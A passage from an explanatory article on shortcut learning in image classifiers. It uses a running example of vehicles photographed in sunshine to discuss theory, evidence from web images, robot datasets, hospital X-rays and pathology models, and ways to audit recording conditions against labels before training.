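Most of the reliance on brightness develops in the first steps of training. All 1,000 photographs push the vehicle weight up, while 950 push the brightness weight up and 50 push it down, so brightness at first grows 90% as fast as the vehicle weight. Later, the 50 exceptions have larger losses than the rest and push harder. They stop the brightness weight from growing once each exception has 19 times the loss of a typical photograph, but they never make it shrink. It settles at half of ln 19, the same weight it would have if brightness were the only feature. The vehicle weight keeps growing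 beyond that, but more and more slowly, because all the losses are shrinking.

The last column shows how clear a vehicle must be for the model to recognise it under cloud. If the view is a fraction *s* as strong as in training, the score is *s* × *v* − *b*, which is positive only when *s* is greater than *b* / *v*. At time 10, the model misses a cloudy vehicle that looks half as strong as usual. By time 1,000, it recognises that vehicle but still misses one that looks a fifth as strong as usual. Halving *b* / *v* again takes about a thousand times as long. With equal numbers in all four cells, the brightness weight would have stayed at zero. Reweighting, discussed later, relies on this.

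Nagarajan and colleagues prove the general result for linear models. Even when the classifier with the widest possible margin would ignore the spurious feature, the trained model's reliance on that feature fades only in proportion to 1 / ln *t*, where *t* is training time. It fades more slowly when the feature is more strongly correlated with the label.

They also found the effect in neural networks. They put each image into a dataset twice, once with a spurious feature that agreed with its label and once with one that disagreed, then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. The copies add no new information and do not change which boundary has the widest margin, yet networks trained on the enlarged set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. This is strong evidence that the proportions alone matter, though the experiment used only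 digits and small photographs.

### Exceptions are cheap to memorise

In the two-weight model, every vehicle looks the same, so a rule that works for the 50 exceptions also works for the other 950. Real vehicles vary, and Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a model needs larger weights when it has to classify more images by the objects themselves. They suspect that larger collections contain more unusual examples, but do not prove it.

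This gives training two ways to fit all 1,000 photographs. It can learn a vehicle rule that covers every photograph, which takes large weights, or it can use brightness for the 950 and add a limited rule for the 50 exceptions. When a linear model can separate the data, long training tends towards the smallest weights that classify every example by a fixed margin, so it will use brightness whenever that makes the total size of the weights smaller. The Waterbirds network described earlier seems to have fit its data in the second way.

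Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into bounds for linear models. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. If the spurious feature is always +1 or −1, its weight is at least about 1 − 2√*r* and at most 1/*r* − 1, leaving out some correction terms. If *r* is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the weather in a photograph with a margin of 1 would then reduce the margin by 1.2, and the model would misclassify the photograph. If *r* is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and the model is fairly safe from this error. The lower bound is uninformative when *r* is above 0.25, and Nagarajan and colleagues did not intend it to be tight.

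Nagarajan and colleagues' tests with a ResNet, a standard image network, are consistent with the argument but do not isolate the effect it describes. In one test, they added a coloured line to small photographs, and the line's colour was correlated with the label only in training. Accuracy fell by about 10% or more when the correlation changed. In another, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by about 20% or more when every test picture was green. They traced this to a correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels that people would not see. A cross-table of animal and tint, like the one for vehicles and weather, would not have revealed this correlation.

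### Predictivity and availability

To tell the two reasons apart, researchers need to measure a cue's accuracy and its ease of learning separately. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the cue points to the right label. In the original photographs, it is 0.95 for brightness and 0.90 for the vehicle cue. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the cue.

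Each generated dataset had an intended cue with a predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut that was no more predictive, and usually less. Scaling the shortcut up, to as much as 64 times the size of the intended cue, made it more available. The degree to which each network's answers followed the shortcut was measured, and the same measure for an ideal classifier was subtracted, because an ideal classifier would also use the shortcut to some extent.

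When the two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. If it was sufficiently larger, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased in this way. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it.

A test with images gave the same result. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was a cue to the label. A ResNet relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. This could help explain why backgrounds, which usually fill most of a photograph, so often become shortcuts.

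Hermann and colleagues then used images from Waterbirds, with the bird matching the label 99% of the time. By the earlier calculation, an ideal learner would give the bird log-odds of ln 99, or 4.60, and would favour it over any background that matched the label less often. But as the background became more predictive in training, the networks' accuracy on birds over the wrong background fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking out its colour made the networks more accurate on those birds.

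The last result is good evidence that availability matters, because the background's predictivity stayed the same while its appearance changed. The comparison with the ideal classifier is less convincing, because that classifier receives the types of bird and background, while a network has to work them out from pixels, and some birds are small or hard to identify. Part of the gap could therefore come from noisy evidence about the bird, the first of the two reasons. The artificial datasets do not have this problem.

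### The neural tangent kernel

Some theorists use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to explain the order in which networks learn features. The NTK is a table with a row and a column for every training example. Each entry measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Two sunny photographs would have a large entry, because a step that raises the score of one also raises the other's. In a linear model, the entry is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two images.

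The table normally changes as the network learns. In an infinitely wide network it stays fixed, so we can calculate the whole course of training. The calculation splits the network's output into patterns called eigenfunctions, such as "high for sunny pictures, low for cloudy ones". With a squared-error loss, the error in each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time, and λ is a number called the pattern's eigenvalue. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

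Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculated these patterns for a linear network whose training examples form clusters of different sizes. As an illustration, suppose the four cells of the vehicle data form clusters in perpendicular directions, each centred one unit from zero with a variance of 0.1 in every direction. The eigenvalue of each cluster's direction is then the variance plus the cluster's share of the data:

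sunny vehicles: 0.1 + 0.475 = 0.575

cloudy vehicles: 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125

The network learns the sunny vehicles 4.6 times as fast, and Lim and colleagues show that the cloudy ones do not eventually catch up. After training, the weight on each direction equals the cluster's share divided by its eigenvalue, which gives a weight of 0.83 for sunny vehicles and 0.20 for cloudy ones. A typical cloudy vehicle scores only 0.20 when the target is 1, so a little opposing evidence can outweigh it.

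This result depends on the variance. If it were 0.001, the two weights would be 0.998 and 0.96, and the imbalance would hardly matter. Hermann and colleagues assumed a very small variance in their kernel analysis, and found an availability bias in networks with ReLU units (a common nonlinear type) but not in linear networks. Lim and colleagues consider that assumption risky for real data. The analyses also differ in that Hermann and colleagues changed the size of a feature, while Lim and colleagues changed how many examples share it. Linear models may therefore be affected by how many examples share a feature but not by its size.

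The kernel analysis also gives reason to doubt that the search for wide margins is the main cause of shortcuts. Lim and colleagues considered a training method that penalises large outputs, which keeps the margin from growing. When the penalty is strong, the boundary approaches the one squared-error training would produce, which still leans towards the larger clusters.

Lim and colleagues' evidence from real images is weaker. They defined availability as the match between a set of labels and the kernel's leading patterns, then compared the availability of the true labels with that of "shortcut labels" describing what a network had learned. In Waterbirds, the shortcut label was "waterbird" only for waterbirds over water. Its availability was 0.015 higher, but the spread across five runs was 0.045, so the difference could easily be zero. For a set of celebrity faces, the difference was 0.020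 with a spread of 0.016. Small differences are to be expected because the shortcut labels agreed with the true ones on about 99% of the training images. Lim and colleagues also chose the shortcut labels after looking at the network's predictions, so the test is less independent than it appears.

### What the theories predict when the correlation changes

All these accounts predict that a stronger correlation in training leads to a larger failure when the correlation reverses. Nagarajan and colleagues found this with digits, where a linear model's accuracy on reversed data fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation in training.

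The accounts differ on which photographs the model will get wrong. A network that uses brightness only because some vehicles are hard to see should still find a van in full view under cloud, but one that uses brightness because it is easier to learn may miss that van too. Comparing accuracy on clearly visible and poorly visible vehicles under cloud could distinguish the two accounts, while average accuracy across all the cloudy photographs would not.

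A network's confidence is another clue to what it has learned. An ideal learner with the original two cues would be only 68% confident when they disagree, whereas a network that had learned nothing about vehicles would be about 95% confident, because it could not detect the disagreement. Shah and colleagues argue that simplicity bias could explain why networks are often too confident.

The two-weight model also predicts failures without any reversal. At training time 100, an empty scene on a day three times as bright as the training days would score −3.83 + 3 × 1.43, or about 0.46, and the model would wrongly classify it as containing a vehicle. A test that changes only how often sun and vehicles occur together would not reveal this failure.

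It is uncertain how far these results apply to large networks. The proofs concern linear models or networks with one hidden layer, usually with a few well-defined features. Hermann and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks also relies on an approximation of the kernel, and the bias appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure. The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

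Researchers have no agreed definition of "simple". *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) calls availability much harder to define than predictivity and lists several definitions of simplicity, including slow variation across the input and how easily a linear model can read the feature from an untrained network. Without a definition that applies before training, it is easy to call a cue simple only after a network has used it.

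The network's initial weights also matter. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet to tell cats from dogs when 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. Starting from random weights, the network came closest to a rule that answers "cat" only for dark cats and "dog" for everything else, so it misclassified most light-coloured cats as dogs. When the network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes cats and dogs, its answers were closer to the true labels. These labels also had the higher availability, so the animal may have been the easier cue for that network.

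## Do larger and more varied datasets remove the problem?

Collecting more data removes a shortcut only if the new examples weaken the association between the label and the recording condition. If the vehicle team sent the same photographers out for another 9,000 pictures on the same schedule, 95% of the vehicles would still be in sunshine, and the brightness rule would still score 95% on a random split. Data from many sources might weaken the association, because different photographers have different habits. Studies of web photographs, robot recordings and hospital images show that adding sources sometimes helps, but that combining two sources can create an association that neither had alone.

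### The case for optimism

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen argues that the neural networks of 2017 would be unlikely to make the mistake in the tank story. One reason is that developers usually standardise the pixel values of their images, which should remove differences in overall brightness. They also train on randomly altered copies of each picture (shifted, cropped, recoloured, brightened, darkened or recompressed), which makes these properties unreliable clues. The convolutional networks common at the time also rely more on edges and shapes than on averages.

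The rest of Branwen's argument concerns ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million images from a great variety of people, places and cameras. Branwen thinks a shortcut that works for many of those classes at once would be difficult to find, and expects training to replace shortcuts for single classes with more general pattern recognition. A team with only a few hundred pictures would normally start from a network already trained on ImageNet, often without changing its lower layers, so the new network would inherit the earlier one's tendency to rely on shapes.

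As evidence, Branwen cites a 2011 study in which Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on one public collection and tested them on another. A car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when tested on PASCAL, but no classifier fell to near zero. Staying well above zero is a low bar, because even the pure brightness rule would score 50% on photographs in which weather and vehicles were unrelated.

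Standardising removes brightness only if developers do it separately for each picture. Suppose sunny photographs have an average pixel value of 150 and cloudy ones 100. Subtracting each picture's own average brings both to 0. Subtracting one fixed value, such as 125, from every picture leaves them at 25 and −25, as easy to tell apart as before. Neither method removes the shadows. The claim about variety matters more because it would also apply to conditions that nobody had thought to remove.

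### Camera settings in web photographs

Photographers who have never met can still photograph the same subject in the same way. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined about 40 million captioned web images from the LAION collection whose files still recorded the camera's settings. Pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. Adding more photographers would not remove the association between football and long focal lengths if they all used long lenses for football too.

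Settings like these leave faint traces in the pixels, as JPEG compression does. Stojnić and colleagues used two measures of how a network handles these traces. One is *metadata prediction*, in which they freeze a trained network and train a simple linear classifier to predict the setting from the network's output. A high score shows that the network retains information about the setting, though the network may not use it.

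The other measure, *semantic prediction distraction*, tests whether information about compression affects how a network classifies pictures. The researchers classify each test picture twice by finding the training pictures that the network represents most similarly. In one run, training pictures of the correct class have the same compression as the test picture and all the others have a different one. In the other run, they reverse this. A network that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression interferes. A similar test for cameras checks whether a network finds a matching picture less often when the wrong candidates come from the same type of camera as the test picture.

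Stojnić and colleagues first compared networks trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, with networks trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes and over 14 million images. Compression settings were more closely associated with classes in the larger dataset. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k. (It is 0.9 for weather and vehicles in the thousand photographs.) Networks trained on the larger dataset retained more information about the settings and were more distracted by them.

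This comparison is only suggestive. The networks were ready-made and their training differed slightly, and the two datasets differ in many ways besides compression. The values are also small enough for chance to matter. With this many classes, an uncorrected V would be about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k even if class and compression were unrelated. If the published values are uncorrected, removing the part due to chance leaves about 0.04 and 0.05, which keeps the order the same but with a narrow gap.

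The controlled experiments are much stronger evidence. Stojnić and colleagues randomly assigned each class in ImageNet-1k one of 22 compression settings, then recompressed every picture. Each picture received its class's setting with a given probability, and otherwise a random one. They made versions of the dataset with probabilities from 0 to 100% and trained a ResNet on each. As the association between class and setting grew stronger, the network retained more information about compression, and compression interfered more with its predictions. The network also became better at recognising resizing and the make of camera, which the researchers had not manipulated, so it had apparently become more sensitive to many kinds of fine traces. The results were the same for two networks of another type, and when the researchers manipulated resizing instead of compression.

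Accuracy changed as it does with the brightness rule. On test pictures recompressed the same way as the training pictures, it rose with the strength of the association. On the original test pictures, it stayed about the same when the association was weak and fell when the association was strong.

The experiment also counts against the argument that no trick works for many classes at once. With 1,000 classes and 22 compression settings, about 45 classes shared each setting, so a network could never identify a class by compression alone. But the setting still narrowed the possibilities to about 45, and the networks used it along with what they had learned about the objects. Tying some classes completely to a setting seemed to have more effect than tying every class to one loosely. That is a concern for collections like the extended PlantVillage, where some classes have only laboratory pictures.

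To study camera settings, Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures from LAION. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics, used these as classes, and treated each combination of camera manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity as one recording condition.

| Set | How they chose the pictures | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker association | Equal numbers from each topic within every combination of settings | 0.166 |
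| Natural association | At random | 0.255 |
| Stronger association | Only the 40 commonest topics for each combination of settings | 0.396 |

They trained networks from scratch on each set to match pictures with captions. Distraction was higher with the stronger association and tended to be lower with the weaker one. Object recognition was best with the weaker association and worst with the stronger one. The results for metadata prediction were less clear. The three sets contain different pictures, so part of the difference in recognition may be unrelated to the camera. This objection applies less to the distraction results, because they compare two conditions for the same network.

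### How much of the optimistic case survives

Several of these results support Branwen's argument. Weak associations did not noticeably reduce accuracy, and the natural association between compression and class in ImageNet is weak. Stojnić and colleagues also examined the networks layer by layer. In a ResNet trained on the original ImageNet, information about compression grew over the first three of its five blocks and then shrank, so the later layers had learned to discard much of it. In a ResNet trained with a strong association, this information kept growing.

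The same result weakens the argument about pretrained networks. The compression setting was recoverable from all the ResNets after only two blocks. A team that freezes the lower layers of such a network therefore keeps the compression traces, and the layers it retrains can use those traces if compression is associated with the team's labels.

Training on altered copies of the images reduced the distraction. The default training already included a standard set of alterations, and removing any of them usually made the network more sensitive to distraction. Adding random colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale cut the distraction by about half or more.

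| | Default training | With colour changes, blur and greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet-1k | 78.2% | 77.3% |
| Distraction by compression, in points | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Distraction by resizing, in points | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Distraction by type of camera, in points | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Compression setting guessed correctly (chance 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% |

The network retained much information about compression, as the last row shows, but used it less. Accuracy on a separate test set of sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. That gain may have little to do with compression, since training on greyscale pictures would help with sketches anyway.

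These alterations are safe only if they leave the intended cue intact. The drop of 0.9 percentage points on ImageNet is small, but a model may need a lesion's colour to identify a leaf disease, and blur could erase a thin fracture line.

Generated images do not avoid the problem either. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images from the image generator Stable Diffusion and saved every image with the same high-quality compression. Compression still affected the networks' results by 2.0 points, and resizing by 6.1. The researchers suggest that the generator had reproduced the traces of processing in its own training images, including the link between those traces and the subjects shown.

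### Robot data from many laboratories

Robotics researchers pool data because a single laboratory can record only a limited amount. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings, combines sub-datasets that different groups made with their own robots, rooms and cameras. Developers use it to train general-purpose robot policies, which turn camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements.

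Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that this way of pooling produces shortcuts. Of the 182,158 tasks they counted in the collection, only 165 were shared between sub-datasets. In a simulated test, they told three policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset from the spoon task.

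To explain this, Xing and colleagues calculate how much a recording condition, such as the camera's viewpoint, reveals about the task. Entropy, written *H*, measures variety in bits, and *k* equally common values have an entropy of log₂ *k*. The mutual information, *I*, is the number of bits that the viewpoint reveals about the task. They divide it by the average of the two entropies, which gives a value between 0 and 1:

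2*I* / (*H*(task) + *H*(viewpoint))

Suppose two sub-datasets of equal size have no tasks and no viewpoints in common, and that task and viewpoint are unrelated inside each. Identifying a task in the pooled data takes one bit to say which sub-dataset it comes from, plus the average entropy of the tasks within a sub-dataset. The same holds for viewpoints:

*H*(task) = 1 + (*H*(task₁) + *H*(task₂)) / 2

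*H*(viewpoint) = 1 + (*H*(viewpoint₁) + *H*(viewpoint₂)) / 2

The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from and nothing else about the task, so *I* is exactly 1 bit. If *C* is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, the value becomes:

2 / (2 + *C*/2) = 4 / (*C* + 4)

If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the value is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, *C* is 8, and the value falls to 4/12, or about 0.33.

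Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within each sub-dataset weakens the spurious correlation, but the value falls only because the entropies in the denominator have grown. The mutual information is still 1 bit. Suppose the vehicle team photographed every vehicle in one of four kinds of sunshine and every empty scene under one of four kinds of cloud. *C* would be 4 and the value would be 0.5, yet the weather would still predict the label correctly every time. Variety of this kind can make a shortcut harder to learn, but it adds no examples in which the shortcut fails.

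More variety seemed to make the shortcut harder to learn in experiments with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a plate, and each of two sub-datasets paired its own range of viewpoints with its own starting positions for the bowl. Xing and colleagues then tested three policies with the pairings swapped. Widening the range of viewpoints in each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced the use of the shortcut and raised the success rate from zero. More starting positions helped the two policies that received written instructions, but not the third, which had only images. The researchers chose the ranges to capture the point where behaviour changed, so we can't infer from these results how much variety a real dataset would need.

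Adding viewpoints made the problem worse when each viewpoint was used for only one task. With ten equally common tasks and two viewpoints, each covering five tasks, the viewpoint gives 1 bit of information about the task, and the normalised value is 0.46. With ten viewpoints, one per task, the viewpoint fully identifies the task, giving 3.32 bits and a normalised value of 1. When Xing and colleagues made this change in training, one policy's success in new combinations dropped to zero.

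They found the same fault inside an existing sub-dataset from Berkeley, where people moving in the background changed the scene at about the same times as the task changed. In another sub-dataset, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, which they considered harmless.

### A third object seen from both sides

Xing and colleagues also tested a real robot arm with two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all from the right. Both bags were always on the table, so only the instruction specified which one to move. They fine-tuned π0, a policy pretrained on a large amount of robot data, on these recordings, then gave it each instruction with the view from the other camera.

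They next added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. In a separate attempt, they used software to generate each original scene from the other camera's viewpoint. Evaluators watched every trial and scored it 1 if the robot clearly took the shortcut, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success in swapped combinations |
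|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The test was small, with one arm, two cameras and 10 trials per condition. If each figure covers both swapped combinations, success rose from 4 trials in 20 to 15 in 20, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But adding the third object also added recordings, and the researchers did not compare this with adding the same number of recordings from one camera, so part of the improvement may have come from having more data.

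With the third object added, the policy could no longer choose the right object from the viewpoint alone, even though the training data still had no tissue bag filmed from the right and no snack bag filmed from the left. From either camera, it had to use the instruction to choose between two objects, and what it learned carried over to the combinations missing from the training data. This may not work for an ordinary classifier, which receives no instruction. If the vehicle team had a fully confounded dataset and added pictures of tents in both kinds of weather, a model could learn to recognise tents and still use the weather to classify everything else.

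### Pooling hospitals

Two sources can each be free of a spurious correlation and still produce one when pooled. Suppose that 90% of the motoring club's pictures show vehicles and 90% are sunny, with no association between the two, and that both figures are 10% for the walking club. If the clubs contribute equally, the pooled collection looks like this:

| | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 41% | 9% |
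| No vehicle | 9% | 41% |

The brightness rule is right on 82% of these pictures, although weather and vehicles are unrelated within each club. The example also shows a mistake in a second formula by Xing and colleagues, an upper limit on the association between sub-datasets that overlap. Since both clubs have both subjects and both kinds of weather, the formula gives an upper limit of 0, but the actual normalised value is 0.32. Their proof assumes that anything found in both sources is uninformative about the source, which is true only if it is equally common in both.

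Hospitals differ in the same way, because they treat different patients. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect each of nine labels in four public collections of chest X-rays. They compared networks trained on one hospital's images with networks trained on those plus a second hospital's, and tested both on new images from both hospitals. They judged each network by its lowest accuracy across four groups, which for pneumonia were the patients with and without it at each hospital.

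The added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test, so they should have been as useful as any new data could be. But they lowered accuracy in the worst cell in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images the same, so that a second hospital added variety but no extra data, accuracy in the worst cell fell in 51% of comparisons.

Networks trained to detect a disease represented the X-rays in a way that revealed the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from their training. Another network, given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each X-ray, could tell one pair of collections from the other pair 99.6% of the time. The researchers had standardised every image with the same fixed values from ImageNet, which preserves differences in brightness between hospitals.

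Adding a hospital where few patients had the disease tended to do the most harm. A shortcut would raise accuracy on images where guessing from the hospital gives the right answer and lower it on images where it gives the wrong one, and this happened in 37 of the 47 cases. A simpler explanation could be that a network trained on data where the disease is rarer will predict it less often and so miss more patients, but that should affect both hospitals alike.

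Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped for an enlarged heart and often hurt for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that the networks relied more on the hospital for pneumonia because pneumonia is harder to see than an enlarged heart. Zech and colleagues found that a network trained on pooled data did at least as well at a third hospital as networks trained on data from one hospital. The two sets of results are compatible because Zech and colleagues measured AUC, which can improve while accuracy in one cell gets worse.

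Compton and colleagues also tried discarding images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This can mean losing most of a dataset. For example, pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% of the 113,000 in another, so matching the rates would mean discarding about four fifths of the second collection. Balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but training on both hospitals beat training on one in only 33 of those. Where pooling had already helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because of the lost images.

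### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and laboratories differ in their stains, procedures and scanners. Developers now train large networks called pathology foundation models on slides from many hospitals, usually without labels, and other teams adapt them to particular diagnoses. If training on varied sources were enough to remove the problem, these models should have learned to ignore which hospital a slide came from.

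Larger and more varied datasets had not removed the problem when de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They took 2,000 small image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres, choosing types that several of the centres had supplied. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches that a model represented most similarly. Their robustness index is the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. If 20 neighbours shared the cancer type and 25 shared the centre, the index would be 0.8.

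Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, worse than the earlier Phikon's 0.84, although the newer versions of two other models had improved. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's output identified the medical centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

To test whether the centre caused errors, de Jong and colleagues classified each patch's cancer type from its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of those neighbours should have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. Patches from the same slide cannot explain this, because they share the patch's cancer type and so could not have led to a wrong answer. A classifier trained on the model's output might learn to give the centre less weight than nearest neighbours do.

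*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a larger benchmark used in later work, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models and found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, on a scale that is not comparable with the ratios above. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. This is some of the best evidence that more data helps, though these models may also differ in size and training method. No model was fully robust, and correcting both the stains and the models' output did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

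*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models on three benchmarks and found that the order was much the same on each (a correlation of about 0.90), so robustness seems to depend on the model and not just on the test. Robustness can also improve after the initial training. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training aimed at stains and scanners raised the PathoROB score of every model tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, bringing most scores close to 0.9. The models became slightly worse at grouping patches of the same class on one of the three datasets, but this loss was small compared with the gain.

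### Which kind of variety helps?

The number of sources matters less than whether the same conditions occur with different labels. More pictures on the vehicle team's old schedule would leave *q*, the accuracy of the brightness rule, at 0.95. Adding 56 pictures of vehicles under cloud and empty scenes in sunshine would lower it to 950 / 1,056, just under 0.90, and the vehicle rule would then score higher on a random split. If the team spread its new pictures evenly over all four cells, it would need just over 125 to get the same result. A network might still rely on brightness because it is easier to learn, but doing so would no longer give the higher test score.

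Adding a hospital or laboratory helps if it has a similar mix of labels to the others, or at least supplies some of the combinations they lack. If it has different equipment and a different mix of labels, it adds variety but also a new clue to the label, and the net effect can go either way, as it did for the chest X-rays. When the subject influences how it is photographed, as with football and long lenses, even a perfectly representative sample will contain the association. Developers then have to ask for unusual pictures, such as football through a wide lens, or alter the ones they have.

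## How can the correlation be found in the data before training?

A team can find many spurious correlations before training its main model by using a few tables and some small test models. Tests of whether a trained model uses such a correlation come later. This section starts with the checks that take the least effort.

### List the recording conditions

Image files often contain the date, dimensions, compression and camera settings, and logs may record the session, site, device and operator. The people who collected the data may also remember details that nobody wrote down, such as photographing one box of insects before opening the next.

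Some published datasets come with a datasheet, which contains answers to a standard list of questions that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The questions cover how the collectors obtained the examples, what equipment or software they used, who did the work, over what period, and how they chose any sample from a larger set. The answers usually describe the dataset as a whole, but the audit needs the conditions for each example. For instance, "Two cameras, March to June" does not show whether one camera took all the vehicle pictures.

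Public datasets do not always list the camera and clinic each image came from. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, audited ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 training images of skin lesions. The metadata they used gave the year and the image size but not the camera or clinic, so they treated image size as a possible stand-in for both.

A missing entry can be informative too. Drenkow and colleagues also audited intensive care records, where many of the attributes that a model could most easily detect were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. For the skin images, they left out every image with a missing attribute, which could hide an association between incomplete records and the diagnosis. Treating "missing" as its own value avoids this.

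### Compare each condition with the label

The next step is to make a table of each condition against the label, like the one for weather and vehicles. Stojnić and colleagues measured such associations in ImageNet with Cramér's V, which compares the actual counts with those expected if there were no association. If weather and vehicles were unrelated, each cell would have 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 250 photographs. The actual counts all differ from this by 225. Squaring each difference, dividing by the expected count and adding the results gives the statistic χ²:

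χ² = 4 × 225² / 250 = 810

V = √(χ² / (*n* × (*k* − 1))) = √(810 / 1,000) = 0.9

Here *n* is the number of examples, and *k* is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

Mutual information measures how much the condition reduces uncertainty about the label. Without the weather, the two labels are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. Given the weather, one label has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, which leaves:

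−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.29, or about 0.71 bits. It falls quickly as the association weakens, so a small value can be easy to dismiss. For a table with equal totals, like this one, the two measures compare as follows:

| Photographs that fit the pattern | Cramér's V | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 63% | 0.26 | 0.05 |
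| 75% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Small samples produce associations by chance. Suppose that in a pilot of 20 photographs, 7 of the 10 vehicles are in sun but only 3 of the 10 empty scenes are, which gives a V of 0.4. In a permutation test, the team shuffles the labels many times and recalculates V each time. About 18% of shuffles would give a V of at least 0.4, so the pilot is weak evidence about how the photographers work. With 200 photographs in the same proportions, almost no shuffles would give a V that high.

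The test also helps when a condition has many values. If every photograph had its own session number, the number would identify the label perfectly and give 1 bit of information. Every shuffle would also give 1 bit, so the test would correctly show nothing unusual.

Photographs from one session are not independent, so if each session has only one label and one kind of weather, the team should shuffle whole sessions. Suppose there are four sessions, two of vehicles in sun and two of empty scenes under cloud. A third of the possible arrangements have an association this strong, so it could easily be due to chance. The dataset is still fully confounded, though, and a model can exploit a chance association as easily as a planned one. The test is therefore useful for judging whether an association in a sample is likely to hold in the rest of a collection, but a result consistent with chance is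 not a reason to ignore a strong association in the complete dataset.

A high V shows that the association exists in the data, but not that the condition is visible in the input. A low V rules out a strong association for that condition alone, but not for its combinations with other conditions.

### Predict the label from metadata alone

Two conditions can reveal the label together when neither does so alone. Suppose the team uses two cameras and works mornings and afternoons:

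| | Camera A, morning | Camera A, afternoon | Camera B, morning | Camera B, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| No vehicle | 0 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

Each camera took 250 pictures of each kind, and so did each shift, so V is 0 for both conditions. But camera and shift together identify every label. To find such combinations, the team can train a small classifier on the metadata alone. The classifier must be able to combine conditions, because a simple linear one would do no better than guessing here.

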